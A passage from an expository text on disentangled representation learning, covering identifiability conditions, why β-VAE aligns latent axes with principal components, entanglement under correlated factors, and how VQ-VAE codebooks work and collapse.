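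Bonheme and Grzes checked this on 9,000 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had released. For β-TCVAE on Noisy-dSprites, the total correlation of the means reached about 2 nats with all ten units. With only the active units, which affect the decoded image, it stayed below 0.04, much like that of the samples. The active units are therefore about as uncorrelated in the means as in the samples, and someone reading a code can mostly ignore the passive ones.

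Passive units can still carry some information, however. Bonheme and Grzes found that a classifier could extract some information about the dSprites factors from their means, and more as β rose, but none from their sampled values. In *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found that including passive units gave later classifiers a small but consistent advantage once all units were put on a common scale. Collapse may therefore shrink information as well as remove it. The remaining information can help prediction, but a latent traversal of a passive unit still shows nothing, because the decoder does not respond to that unit.

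### Assumptions that make factors identifiable

The theorem applies to methods that receive only unlabelled images and assume only that the factors are independent. Guarantees become possible with extra information about the images or stronger assumptions about the program that generated them.

#### An additional observed variable

Khemakhem and colleagues proposed the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, which uses a second observation u for every image. This could be a class label or the time at which a camera took the picture. The prior now depends on u:

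p(z|u) = ∏ p(zᵢ|u)

The factors must be independent for any given value of u, but their distributions change with u.

The rotated blob shows why this helps. Suppose u divides the images into two groups of equal size. In group A, horizontal position has variance 4 and vertical position has variance 1. In group B, the variances are reversed. The covariance of the rotated variables v₁ and v₂ is half the difference between the variances of z₂ and z₁, which is −1.5 in group A and +1.5 in group B. Pooling the groups cancels these covariances, so v₁ and v₂ look uncorrelated. But their correlation is −0.6 within group A and 0.6 within group B, so they are not independent given u, and the model can reject them.

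The groups have to differ in the right way. If both groups had factor variances of 4 and 1, one could rescale the factors to variance 1 and then rotate them, and the ambiguity would return. The proof also assumes that different factor values always give different images before noise is added, and that each factor's distribution given u belongs to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the normal distribution.

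Under these conditions, the iVAE recovers the factors up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. If u changes only the means of the factors, a linear mixture of them can remain. On synthetic data with known factors, the iVAE came close to the true joint distribution of factors and observations, while a model without u did not.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) criticises the prior because it can't represent dependencies between factors. Hair length and gender, for example, would have to be independent within every group that u defines.

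#### Pairs of images that share factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images in which some factors have changed and the others have not. Two nearby video frames might form such a pair. If the blob moves only to the right, the code for horizontal and vertical position changes in one unit, but the rotated code changes in both. A method that looks for units that stay the same within a pair can therefore favor the unrotated code.

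No one has to label the factors or record which ones changed. But the pairs must share factors, and two factors that always change together would remain inseparable. Ada-GVAE, one of the methods in the paper, did best when only one factor differed within each pair. As more factors changed, its performance fell steadily and approached that of an ordinary β-VAE.

#### A small number of labels

Labels for a small part of the data can guide training or help choose between finished models. In his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels for about 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough for both purposes on seven data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. For scale, 0.01% of dSprites is about 74 images, and 0.5% of Cars3D is about 88.

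This is an easy solution for anyone who already knows the factors and can recognise them in an image, but it does not help discover unknown ones.

#### Mechanistic independence

A more recent approach restricts how the factors produce the image, and needs no labels, pairs or additional variables. In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by their effects on the observation and assume almost nothing about the factors' distribution. These factors may be strongly correlated, as long as each can vary on its own.

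Their strictest condition, Type D, requires different factors to affect different pixels. In symbols, for every pixel p and every pair of one-dimensional factors i and j,

(∂xₚ/∂zᵢ) · (∂xₚ/∂zⱼ) = 0

In photographs of two lamps that light separate parts of a wall, each lamp's brightness affects its own set of pixels. Two rotated units would each change both lamps, which breaks the condition. A decoder that reproduces the images and satisfies the condition must therefore have one unit per lamp, even if people usually switch the lamps on together.

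The theorem allows a factor to consist of several numbers, such as the position and colour of one object. It then guarantees recovery of the group, but not of the separate numbers within it. It also requires that no factor can be split into smaller parts that satisfy the condition, since a model could otherwise recombine those parts freely.

A weaker condition, Type M, lets the affected sets of pixels overlap as long as neither set contains the other, which allows for shadows and partly hidden objects. The proof then requires further assumptions, including that the learned decoder has no more connections between units and pixels than the true generator.

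Both conditions suit scenes of separate objects better than they suit the properties of a single object. If an upright dSprites square has slightly blurred edges, changing its size alters pixels along all four edges, while moving it horizontally alters only those along the left and right edges. The first set of pixels contains the second, so size and horizontal position fail even the weaker condition.

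## Why separation depends on the data set

Despite the impossibility theorem, β-VAE often gives position, size or colour its own latent unit on the standard benchmarks, although its loss does not refer to these factors and its usual prior is unchanged by any rotation of the code. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) traced this preference for particular axes to the fact that the encoder adds noise to each latent unit independently, which VAE designers had probably chosen for convenience.

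### How noise picks the axes

The argument applies to VAEs in which some latent units have collapsed and the rest are precise, with σ² far below 1. The β-VAEs that Rolínek and colleagues trained were in this state for at least the last 90% of training.

1. The encoder sets σ for each unit separately. Its noise can be wide along one unit and narrow along another, but it can't be wide along a diagonal between them.
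2. The decoder turns this noise into reconstruction error. If a step of size 1 in unit j moves the decoded image by a distance dⱼ, measured across all the pixels, then small amounts of noise add about Σ dⱼ²σⱼ² to the squared error.
3. Precision raises the KL term. When every σ is small, the KL term depends on the noise almost only through −Σ ln σⱼ, so a fixed KL budget fixes the product of the σⱼ. The error is lowest when the units with the largest effects get the most precision, and what remains depends on the product of the distances dⱼ.
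4. Rotating the code changes these distances. With two units, a small square of codes decodes to a parallelogram with sides proportional to d₁ and d₂. Rotation leaves its area unchanged, and for a given area the product of the sides is smallest when they meet at a right angle.

The noise therefore does the least damage when different units change the image in perpendicular directions. Two changes are perpendicular if, for example, they affect different pixels. Principal component analysis also describes data by perpendicular directions, hence the paper's title. The proof treats the decoder as linear around each data point and lets only the noise and the rotation vary, so it covers only part of what happens in training.

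### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each data point is a pair of numbers (3a, b), where a and b are independent standard normal factors. The first number has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, so principal component analysis picks the two original axes. Compare two codes for these data:

- The aligned code has one unit for a and one for b. Noise adds 9σ₁² + σ₂² to the error.
- The rotated code turns the aligned one by 45°, so its units are (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. A step of 1 in either unit moves the data point by √5, and noise adds 5σ₁² + 5σ₂².

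When both codes have the same precision, σ₁σ₂ = 0.01, the aligned code's lowest error is 0.06, at σ₁² = 0.0033 and σ₂² = 0.03. The rotated code's lowest error is 0.10. Reducing that to 0.06 would require lowering σ₁σ₂ to 0.006, which adds ln(0.01/0.006) ≈ 0.51 nats to the KL term for every data point.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. Both codes give the same ln p(x), but a VAE maximizes only a lower bound on it. The ideal noise for the rotated code would be correlated between units, which the encoder can't produce, so the rotated code's bound is about 0.51 nats lower.

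Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) later pointed out in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that perpendicular directions do not fully explain the result. One could also measure the data along the two diagonals of the plane and rescale each measurement to variance 1. These directions are perpendicular, yet each unit again moves the data point by √5, so the error is still 0.10. They proved that in a linear VAE whose units each have variance 1, noise causes the least error along the principal components.

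Rolínek and colleagues tested whether independent noise matters by building a β-VAE whose encoder could correlate the noise between units. On dSprites, its average disentanglement score was only 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder, while the ordinary VAE scored 0.21 and the standard β-VAE scored 0.33 at β = 4. The score resembles MIG but measures how well each unit predicts a factor instead of their mutual information. Among repeated runs of the β-VAE, those whose decoders mapped the units to more nearly perpendicular directions also tended to score higher. Since 0.33 is still far from 1, the mechanism tends to separate the factors in dSprites but does not do so cleanly.

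### When the variances are equal

If the data are instead (3a, 3b), noise adds 9σ₁² + 9σ₂² to the error for the aligned code and for every rotation of it. The error is 0.18 at any angle, so the noise no longer makes one choice of axes better than another.

Rolínek and colleagues produced this failure with a linear β-VAE. They placed points evenly over a rectangle, embedded it in three dimensions and varied the ratio of its sides. The average score was 0.98 at a ratio of 1.5, 0.76 at 1.2 and 0.51 for a square. Four restarts on the square gave four different orientations.

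The square's two factors were independent throughout. Because their distributions were uniform rather than normal, linear independent component analysis could have recovered them. The β-VAE missed them because its noise responds to differences in variance. Higgins and colleagues' first explanation, that the prior favours independent units, is therefore incomplete.

In dSprites, moving a shape one pixel sideways changes about as many pixels as moving it one pixel down, so horizontal and vertical position seem to be another tie, but a nonlinear code may break it. Positions are spread evenly over the image, while the units roughly follow a normal distribution, so the same step in a unit moves the shape about three times as far at z = 0 as at z = 1.5. For a shape near the top of the image and halfway across, the horizontal unit therefore has about three times the effect of the vertical one. This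 is the same 3-to-1 ratio as in the first example, where the noise favours horizontal and vertical axes over diagonal ones.

### What β and the prior contribute

If noise picks the axes, β matters because it controls how much noise there is. Mathieu and colleagues showed this with a change of scale. For one unit, let m = √β μ and s = √β σ. Then

β · KL(μ, σ) = KL(m, s) − ½(β − 1) ln s² + constant

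where KL(μ, σ) is the KL term of a unit with that mean and spread. The decoder can undo the change of scale by dividing its input by √β. A β-VAE is therefore an ordinary VAE with a rescaled code and one extra term, which lowers the loss when the encoder is noisier. At β = 4, doubling s lowers the extra term by about 2.1 nats.

The extra term does not favor any particular latent axes. Mathieu and colleagues also proved that, with a standard normal prior and an encoder whose noise can be correlated across latent dimensions, rotating the latent space in both the encoder and decoder leaves the β-VAE loss unchanged. This agrees with the control experiment by Rolínek and colleagues. Making the noise independent across dimensions breaks the symmetry, and a larger β can strengthen this effect until the noise begins to obscure factors.

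Whether raising β helps in practice is less clear. Mathieu and colleagues trained 100 networks per setting on dSprites and found that, with the standard prior, a larger β did not improve the FactorVAE score. On the same data, Kumar and colleagues had measured a large gain in SAP, and Rolínek and colleagues had measured a moderate gain on their own score. The three teams used different scores and training set-ups, so these results don't show why their findings differ.

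Mathieu and colleagues proposed choosing a prior that changes when rotated. They tried two on dSprites:

- **Unequal variances:** a normal prior with a different variance for each unit, either learned or set from the principal components of the data. It raised the FactorVAE score at a given reconstruction error, and learning the variances worked best.
- **Heavier tails:** independent Student-t distributions, which produce extreme values more often than a normal distribution. These also raised the score with little loss of reconstruction quality, though very heavy tails lowered it again.

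The first result is harder to explain than it looks, because if the encoder sets σ separately for each unit, rescaling the units turns a prior with unequal variances back into the standard one without changing the KL term. Any benefit would then have to come from how training proceeds rather than from where the loss is lowest. But if the encoder uses the same σ for every unit, a unit with a wider prior can hold more information.

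More broadly, they proposed allowing for useful structures other than independence. They added a penalty on the mismatch between the overall code distribution q(z) and the prior, so that one setting controls the noise and another controls how closely the code follows the chosen structure. On FashionMNIST, for example, they used a prior that keeps most units near zero for any one image. Different kinds of clothing then used different units. One unit changed the gap between trouser legs, and another changed the sleeve style on T-shirts, dresses and coats.

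### Altering the benchmark images

If the principal-component account is right, β-VAE should fail on images that have the same factors but a less convenient pattern of variance. Zietlow and colleagues built such images from dSprites and Shapes3D.

1. They trained β-VAE several times on the original images and kept the most entangled run and the most disentangled one.
2. They trained another network to make a small change to each image, based on its true factors. The goal was to make the changed images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. Both encoders stayed fixed and kept receiving the original images, while the decoders adapted.
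3. They applied the changes to the whole data set and trained new models from scratch.

No pixel value could change by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D. Every image kept its original factor values, so the factors remained independent. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size to the original images.

The table gives the average MIG over ten seeds for models with as many latent units as factors. SlowVAE is a VAE that learns from image sequences and assumes that few factors change much from one image to the next. Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) also uses the order of images in a sequence, but it is not a VAE.

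| Method | dSprites, original | dSprites, altered | dSprites, noise | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, altered | Shapes3D, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

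The prediction held on Shapes3D. β-VAE's score dropped from 0.60 to 0.09, close to the 0.06 of a plain autoencoder, while random noise of the same size did no harm. The scores of FactorVAE and β-TCVAE also fell, so penalising total correlation did not prevent the drop.

SlowVAE and PCL both use information about time. SlowVAE has a proof that its factors are identifiable, yet its score on Shapes3D fell by three quarters, while PCL's hardly changed. Much of SlowVAE's success on the original images therefore seems to have come from the same convenient variance that helps β-VAE.

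The dSprites results are weaker evidence because random noise alone lowered β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14, and FactorVAE did worse with noise than with the designed changes. Zietlow and colleagues explain that dSprites images vary relatively little, so noise can hide the weaker factors, such as rotation.

Retuning did not solve the problem. On the altered Shapes3D images, a much stronger penalty recovered some of the lost MIG, but only once the models had begun to switch off necessary units.

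Zietlow and colleagues designed these changes to mislead β-VAE, so the experiment doesn't show how often natural images would mislead it. It also leaves open whether real data have the convenient alignment found in the benchmarks. Someone who applies β-VAE to new data can't assume this alignment, and without known factors they can't compute a score to detect when it is missing.

### When the training factors are correlated

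The benchmarks are also convenient because every combination of factor values is equally common. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) contrast this with foot length and height, which are easy to imagine varying separately but are correlated in real people.

Suppose a model has one unit for height and one for foot length. Its prior makes the units independent, so it generates tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur. This leaves less probability for realistic images. If the two factors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the average loss in ln p(x) equals their total correlation, 0.83 nats.

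A model can avoid this loss by using one unit for overall size (the sum of the two factors, each scaled to variance 1) and another for their difference. The sum and difference are independent, so they fit the prior exactly once rescaled. Träuble and colleagues proved more generally that if the true factors are dependent and the prior is independent, only an entangled code can reach the best possible likelihood. When the factors are independent, separated and entangled codes can reach the same likelihood.

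The encoder's noise also pushes the model toward encoding the sum and the difference of height and foot length, rather than each one separately. In the example, the sum has variance 3.8 and the difference only 0.2. If height and foot length affect the image about equally, the sum and the difference are also the principal components of the images.

#### Which factors became entangled

Träuble and colleagues trained 2,880 models without labels to see how strong this effect is. They used the six methods from the study by Locatello and colleagues, with six regularisation strengths and five seeds. In each data set, they correlated one pair of factors by drawing their values from

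p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2w²))

Here α puts the two factors on the same scale. The width w (σ in the paper) is the spread of the scatter around a straight line, as a fraction of the factors' range, so a smaller w means a stronger correlation. For factors with many evenly spaced values, widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

The table shows an entanglement score for the correlated pair. A higher score means the two factors are harder to separate. The last column gives the median score for the other pairs of factors.

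| Data set and correlated pair | w = 0.2 | w = 0.4 | w = 0.7 | Independent | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and orientation | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the robotic arm's two movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and grows as the correlation gets stronger. On the other two data sets it goes in the same direction but is small, because models already separated the factors less well there and had less separation to lose. Träuble and colleagues also correlated object colour with size and with orientation on Shapes3D, and again the correlated pair was more entangled than the other pairs.

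In the model with the highest DCI-D score among the 180 trained on Shapes3D at w = 0.2, one unit of the code changed size and orientation together, along the line of the correlation. Another changed them at right angles to that line, so the two units resembled the sum and difference in the example. The model separated the remaining factors well, so a score averaged over all the factors can miss the problem.

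This model still encoded both factors, but along the wrong axes. It could reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination that had effectively never occurred in training, and it placed their codes where a straight extension of the existing pattern would put them.

#### Repairs with labels and with pairs

Wrong axes are easy to fix if someone can label a few images. Träuble and colleagues found the two entangled units, fitted a linear regression from them to the two factors, and replaced the units with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, about 0.02% of Shapes3D, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at w = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at w = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels lowered the score at w = 0.2 only slightly further, to 0.15.

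The linear repair failed when the pair was spread across more than two units, or when a factor such as colour had no natural order. A nonlinear predictor helped in these cases.

Träuble and colleagues trained Ada-GVAE without labels on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor. On Shapes3D, it often reached a perfect DCI-D score, even under the strongest correlation. The pairs followed the same correlation, so when the differing factor was one of the two correlated ones, it usually changed only slightly. In principle, even a slight change is enough to distinguish a code that separates the two factors from one that encodes their sum and difference. But pairs that differ in only one factor are the easiest case for Ada-GVAE, and few real image collections contain them.

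### Replacing independence as the goal

These repairs keep the goal of independent units. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) argue in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that this goal is wrong for correlated factors, even when every factor has a label. Height and foot length are correlated, for example, so two units that captured them perfectly would be equally correlated, and forcing the units to be independent would remove information.

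They propose conditional independence instead. Among people of the same height, the value of the height unit should not help predict the value of the foot-length unit, and the same should hold among people with the same foot length. Units for overall size and difference fail this test because, among people of the same height, both still vary with foot length.

Funke and colleagues first compared the goals on a linear problem with two factors, correlated at 0.8 and observed with some noise. The table shows how much of the factors' variance each solution explained, on data like the training data and on data without the correlation.

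| Training goal | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the factors | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Predict them with independent units | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Predict them with conditionally independent units | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The model trained only for prediction used each factor as a clue to the other, which stopped working when the correlation disappeared. The model trained for conditional independence lost one percentage point on the original data and none on the new data.

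For images, the method uses a discriminator, as FactorVAE does, but shuffles codes only among images that share a value of one attribute. Funke and colleagues tested it on a subset of CelebA in which most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. A standard classifier misclassified 49% of non-smiling men, compared with 25% for the conditional method.

The method needs labels for at least some images and handles only categorical factors. Funke and colleagues didn't use a VAE because its loss pushes all units towards unconditional independence, which they wanted to avoid. Their approach can separate known factors, such as gender and smiling, but can't discover unknown ones.

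*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) presents a method that needs no labels. The model encodes two images, takes some latent units from each and decodes the mixture. Training rewards decoded images that are realistic according to a diffusion model trained on the same data set. It also requires the encoder to recover the mixed code from the decoded image, so that the decoder can't ignore the code and produce any realistic image.

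This can separate correlated factors, as long as every combination of their values can occur. For example, if size and orientation each range from 0 to 1, an image where both are 1 has a sum of 2, and an image with size 1 and orientation 0 has a difference of 1. Combining that sum with that difference would require an object of size 1.5, which is impossible. Exchanging size or orientation themselves between images always gives possible values, even when the two are correlated.

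The result depends on the rule for mixing, and the user still has to know what kind of factor to look for in order to choose that rule. For properties such as colour and size, each unit may replace only its counterpart in the other image. When Jung and colleagues instead used a rule meant for scenes with several objects, which lets any unit replace any other, DCI-D on Shapes3D fell from 0.887 to 0.127.

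On the ordinary Shapes3D data, the method averaged 0.975 on the FactorVAE score and 0.837 on DCI-D. With one, two and three correlated pairs of factors, it scored 0.930, 0.997 and 0.965 on FactorVAE and 0.798, 0.806 and 0.801 on DCI-D. The drops are within the variation between seeds.

How impressive this result is depends on the strength of the correlation, which the paper leaves ambiguous. The text describes a correlation of 0.1, while the table of results gives σ = 0.1. If σ is the same measure of width that Träuble and colleagues used, the correlation is about 0.94, stronger than any they tested. Some combinations of factors would then almost never appear in the images from which the diffusion model learns what is realistic, which would strain the method's own assumption. If 0.1 is the correlation itself, the factors were almost independent and the test was easy. Jung and colleagues ran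 three seeds, compared no other method on the correlated data and reported only scores averaged over all the factors, which can hide a single entangled pair.

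## How VQ-VAE replaces numbers with codebook entries

β-VAE and its successors describe an image with a few continuous numbers, and a person reads each number by sliding it along its axis. The vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) has no such axes. Its code is a grid of choices from the codebook, a learned list of vectors called entries. When van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced the model in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, they argued that discrete codes suit language and speech, which people already represent as strings of symbols, and that words can often describe an image concisely.

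### From vectors to entries

A VQ-VAE for 128 × 128 colour images works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the image into a 32 × 32 grid of vectors.
2. For each vector, the program finds the nearest of 512 codebook entries. All positions in the grid share one codebook.
3. The program puts that entry in the vector's place.
4. The decoder reconstructs the image from the grid of entries. It never receives the encoder's original vectors.

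Suppose a much smaller codebook has three two-dimensional entries, e₁ = (0, 0), e₂ = (2, 0) and e₃ = (0, 2), and the encoder's output at one position is h = (1.4, 0.6). The squared distances from h to the entries are 2.32, 0.72 and 3.92, so the decoder receives e₂, the nearest entry. An output of (1.9, 0.1) would give the decoder the same input. The index, 2, is enough to store the choice.

### Training through the lookup

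As with JointVAE's categories, a small change in h usually doesn't change which entry is chosen, so gradient descent has no information about which way to adjust the encoder. VQ-VAE uses the straight-through estimator instead of blending the options. The program calculates how the reconstruction error would change with the decoder's input, (2, 0), and applies that gradient unchanged to the encoder's output, (1.4, 0.6), as if the lookup had not happened. This is an approximation, but the entries and the encoder's outputs lie in the same space, so a direction that would improve one is often useful for the other.

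For example, if a smaller first coordinate would reduce the error, training lowers the first coordinate of h. The decoder still receives e₂ until h is closer to e₁, and then it receives e₁, which is (0, 0).

The copied gradient bypasses the entries, so they need a loss term of their own. The full loss for one position is

L = −ln p(x|eₖ) + ‖sg[h] − eₖ‖² + 0.25 · ‖h − sg[eₖ]‖²

where eₖ is the chosen entry and sg, for "stop-gradient", means that gradient descent treats the bracketed quantity as fixed. (The original paper prints the first term without its minus sign.) The three terms train different parts of the model:

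- The reconstruction error trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder.
- The codebook term moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output.
- The commitment term moves the encoder's output towards the chosen entry. Without it, the outputs could keep growing if the entries learned more slowly than the encoder.

In the example, the codebook term is 0.72 and the commitment term, after multiplying by its weight of 0.25, is 0.18. The exact weight is not critical, since van den Oord and colleagues got similar results with values from 0.1 to 2.

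The codebook term pulls each entry towards the average of the outputs assigned to it, which amounts to k-means clustering during training. A common variant drops this term and sets each entry to a running average of those outputs.

### Why the KL term is constant

The loss has no KL term because that term would never change. The encoder gives probability 1 to a single entry, and during training the prior gives each of the K entries probability 1/K. For one position,

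KL = 1 · ln(1 ÷ 1/K) = ln K

This is also the maximum for a categorical unit in JointVAE. With 512 entries it equals 6.24 nats, or 9 bits, for every image and every setting of the networks. (The uniform prior serves only for training. To generate new images, van den Oord and colleagues afterwards trained a second network to predict likely arrangements of entries.)

Because the KL term is constant, an encoder cannot lower it by ignoring the image, which removes the usual cause of posterior collapse. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this with a decoder that predicts each part of an image from the parts before it. VAEs with decoders this powerful often learn to ignore the code. They compressed each frame from a three-dimensional game environment into three codebook entries, each chosen from 512, for a total of 27 bits. The reconstructions still showed much of the room's layout and the nearby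 walls, so the decoder was using the code.

As with JointVAE's categorical unit, a KL term of ln K does not guarantee an informative code, because the term would still be ln K if the encoder sent every vector to the same codebook entry.

### What the grid keeps, and why it is hard to read

An uncompressed 128 × 128 colour image takes 128 × 128 × 3 × 8 = 393,216 bits. The code takes 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 bits, about 42.7 times fewer. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, van den Oord and colleagues judged the reconstructions only slightly blurrier than the originals.

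"Neural Discrete Representation Learning" also compares VQ-VAE with a continuous VAE on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. It measures bits per dimension, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each colour value of each pixel, so lower is better. The VAE needed 4.51, VQ-VAE needed 4.67, and VIMCO, an earlier method for training discrete units, needed 5.14. VQ-VAE came close to the continuous model, using about 490 more bits per image. These results show that discrete codes can preserve most of an image, but they don't show whether a person can read the codes.

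Codebook entries are hard to read for several reasons. Each entry fills one of the grid's 1,024 positions and describes the image only together with the others. The decoder combines neighbouring positions, so an entry's effect can depend on the entries around it. A latent traversal is impossible because the index numbers have no meaningful order. Entry 17 does not lie between 16 and 18, and swapping the numbers of two entries throughout the model would change nothing. A researcher can replace an entry and decode the result, but each position has 511 alternatives, whereas JointVAE's digit unit has ten settings for the whole image.

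The coordinates of the entry vectors are no easier to interpret. Rotating the encoder's outputs and the codebook together leaves every distance unchanged, and the decoder can undo the rotation, so the loss does not depend on the choice of axes. This may partly explain why VQ-VAE came last in the Shapes3D comparison by Roy and colleagues.

### Voices and phonemes

The speech experiments come closer to testing whether the entries have meaning, because speech has a known set of discrete parts. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE on recordings of 109 speakers, with a code 64 times shorter than the waveform. The decoder received the entries and the speaker's identity. When they encoded one person's speech and decoded it with another person's identity, the voice changed but the words stayed the same. They concluded that the entries had the same meaning across voices. They provided audio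 samples as evidence, but no measurements of how well the conversion worked.

They then compared entries with phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish words. This model had 128 entries and chose one every 40 milliseconds. After training, they assigned each entry whichever of 41 phonemes most often accompanied it. These assignments gave the correct phoneme 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme. The match is impressive because training used no phoneme labels, but the assigned phoneme was still wrong about half the time. Van den Oord and colleagues noted that the meaning of an entry could depend on the entries before it, in which case a mapping that used the sequence would do better.

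Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019) studied the question more thoroughly in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*. They trained a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a VQ-VAE, gave each decoder the speaker's identity, and tested what other networks could recover from the codes. The VQ-VAE's code kept almost no information about the speaker, and predictions of gender from it were close to chance. The other two codes kept more, so giving the decoder the speaker's identity does not fully explain why the VQ-VAE's code lost this information. Doing so still helped, since phoneme accuracy fell by three percentage points without it.

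Chorowski and colleagues mapped codebook entries to phonemes using one set of labelled recordings and tested the mapping on another. Accuracy was 58.6% with 256 entries and 64.5% with 32,768. Always guessing silence, the most common label, gave 16%, and a network of the same design trained on phoneme labels reached 80%. The larger codebook has about 800 entries for every phoneme, and they concluded that the codebooks with the best results were too large for anyone to give each entry its own meaning. They suggested that a small set of units, each with continuous variations, might work better.

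Van den Oord and colleagues claimed less in their 2017 paper than its later reputation might suggest. They claimed that the codes captured important features of the data without supervision, and that the speech codes were "closely related to phonemes". They did not claim that a person could read individual entries in an image code, nor did they test this.

### Codebook collapse

Large codebooks often have unused entries. In codebook collapse, the encoder's outputs are all closest to a few entries, so the rest are never used. Training updates only the chosen entries, so an entry that drops out of use tends to stay unused.

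*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to drift in the encoder. In the three-entry codebook above, some encoder outputs might lie near e₃ = (0, 2). A training step on other images changes the encoder's weights, which could move these outputs to (1.5, 0.5), where they are closest to e₂. Nothing then pulls e₃ toward them, so e₃ is dead unless other outputs move near it. Larger batches should help because they update more entries at each step, and the paper's experiments supported this.

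Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) describe a second cause in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*. If the entries start out much longer than the encoder's outputs, almost every output is closest to the shortest entry, and the others are never updated.

Codebook use is commonly measured by the share of entries that appear at least once in a test set, or by perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the choices. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) interprets perplexity as the effective number of active entries. The two measures can differ greatly. If one of 512 entries accounts for 99% of choices and the others split the remaining 1% equally, the first measure is 100% but the perplexity is only 1.13.

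#### Re-initialising entries

The simplest way to fix rarely used codebook entries is to replace them with recent encoder outputs or slightly altered copies of frequently used ones. Łańcucki and colleagues instead rebuilt the whole codebook at intervals during early training by running k-means on a sample of recent encoder outputs. In an autoencoder with 4,096 entries, trained on historical handwriting, this raised codebook perplexity from 260 to 2,388 and improved the reconstructions.

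In *Finite Scalar Quantization* (2023), Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues used a VQ-VAE in a system that estimates depth from photographs. When they stopped replacing unused codebook entries, the share of the 4,096 entries in use fell from 99% to 0.78%, or about 32. The depth error rose only from 0.468 to 0.490, although the predicted depth maps had jagged edges.

#### Stochastic quantisation

A second approach makes the choice of entry random early in training, so that entries other than the nearest one also get used. Takida, Ikemiya and colleagues (2024) explain the method in *HQ-VAE*, which extends their earlier SQ-VAE to codes with several layers. The program adds noise with variance s² to the encoder's output and then chooses entry k with a probability proportional to

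exp(−dₖ² / 2s²)

where dₖ is the distance from the noisy output to the entry. For a noisy output of (1.4, 0.6) and s² = 1, the three entries in the example have probabilities of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.12. At s² = 0.1, the nearest entry has a probability above 0.999. Training learns s² along with the networks, and s² tends to shrink, so the choice gradually becomes an ordinary lookup.

*Vector Quantized Wasserstein Auto-Encoder* (Vuong, Le and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a penalty that encourages the model to use all codebook entries equally often. This helps reduce the number of unused entries, but real categories are seldom equally common, as CascadeVAE's poor result on neuron types suggests.

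#### Moving the whole codebook

Lu and colleagues proposed two ways to keep entries from going unused. NS-VQ also moves the entries that were not chosen, and moves those closer to the encoder's output more. TransVQ passes the whole codebook through a small network, so adjusting this network moves every entry at once. Both methods brought nearly all entries into use on photographs of faces.

*NSVQ* (2026) uses such updates, replaces unused entries, and later freezes the encoder, which ends the drift. *VP-VAE* (2026) trains the networks separately from the codebook, so neither has to adjust to changes in the other.

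#### Dropping the learned codebook

Mentzer and colleagues' finite scalar quantisation (FSQ) replaces the codebook with a fixed grid. The encoder outputs a few numbers, usually fewer than ten, and FSQ limits each to a small range and rounds it. For example, three numbers with three levels each give 3³ = 27 combinations, which act as the codebook entries. Because these entries are fixed, they can't drift away from the encoder's outputs. The levels of each number also have an order, unlike the indices in a VQ-VAE.

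*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous codes instead of discrete ones. The model finds the principal components of the encoder's output during training and passes on only the position along each component. This gives a list of continuous numbers, ordered by variance, that can be traversed again. In one version, the whole image has a single list. On one face, traversing the first five components changed the lighting, the direction of the head, how masculine or feminine the face looked, the shading and the amount of hair.

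This is weak evidence of readability, because the traversals were chosen from a single data set of faces, without a disentanglement score or a test with people. Some later components mixed properties. The eighth changed the expression together with apparent gender, and the tenth did the same with sunglasses. Principal components also leave the axes undetermined when two directions have equal variance, and linear β-VAEs failed in the same case.

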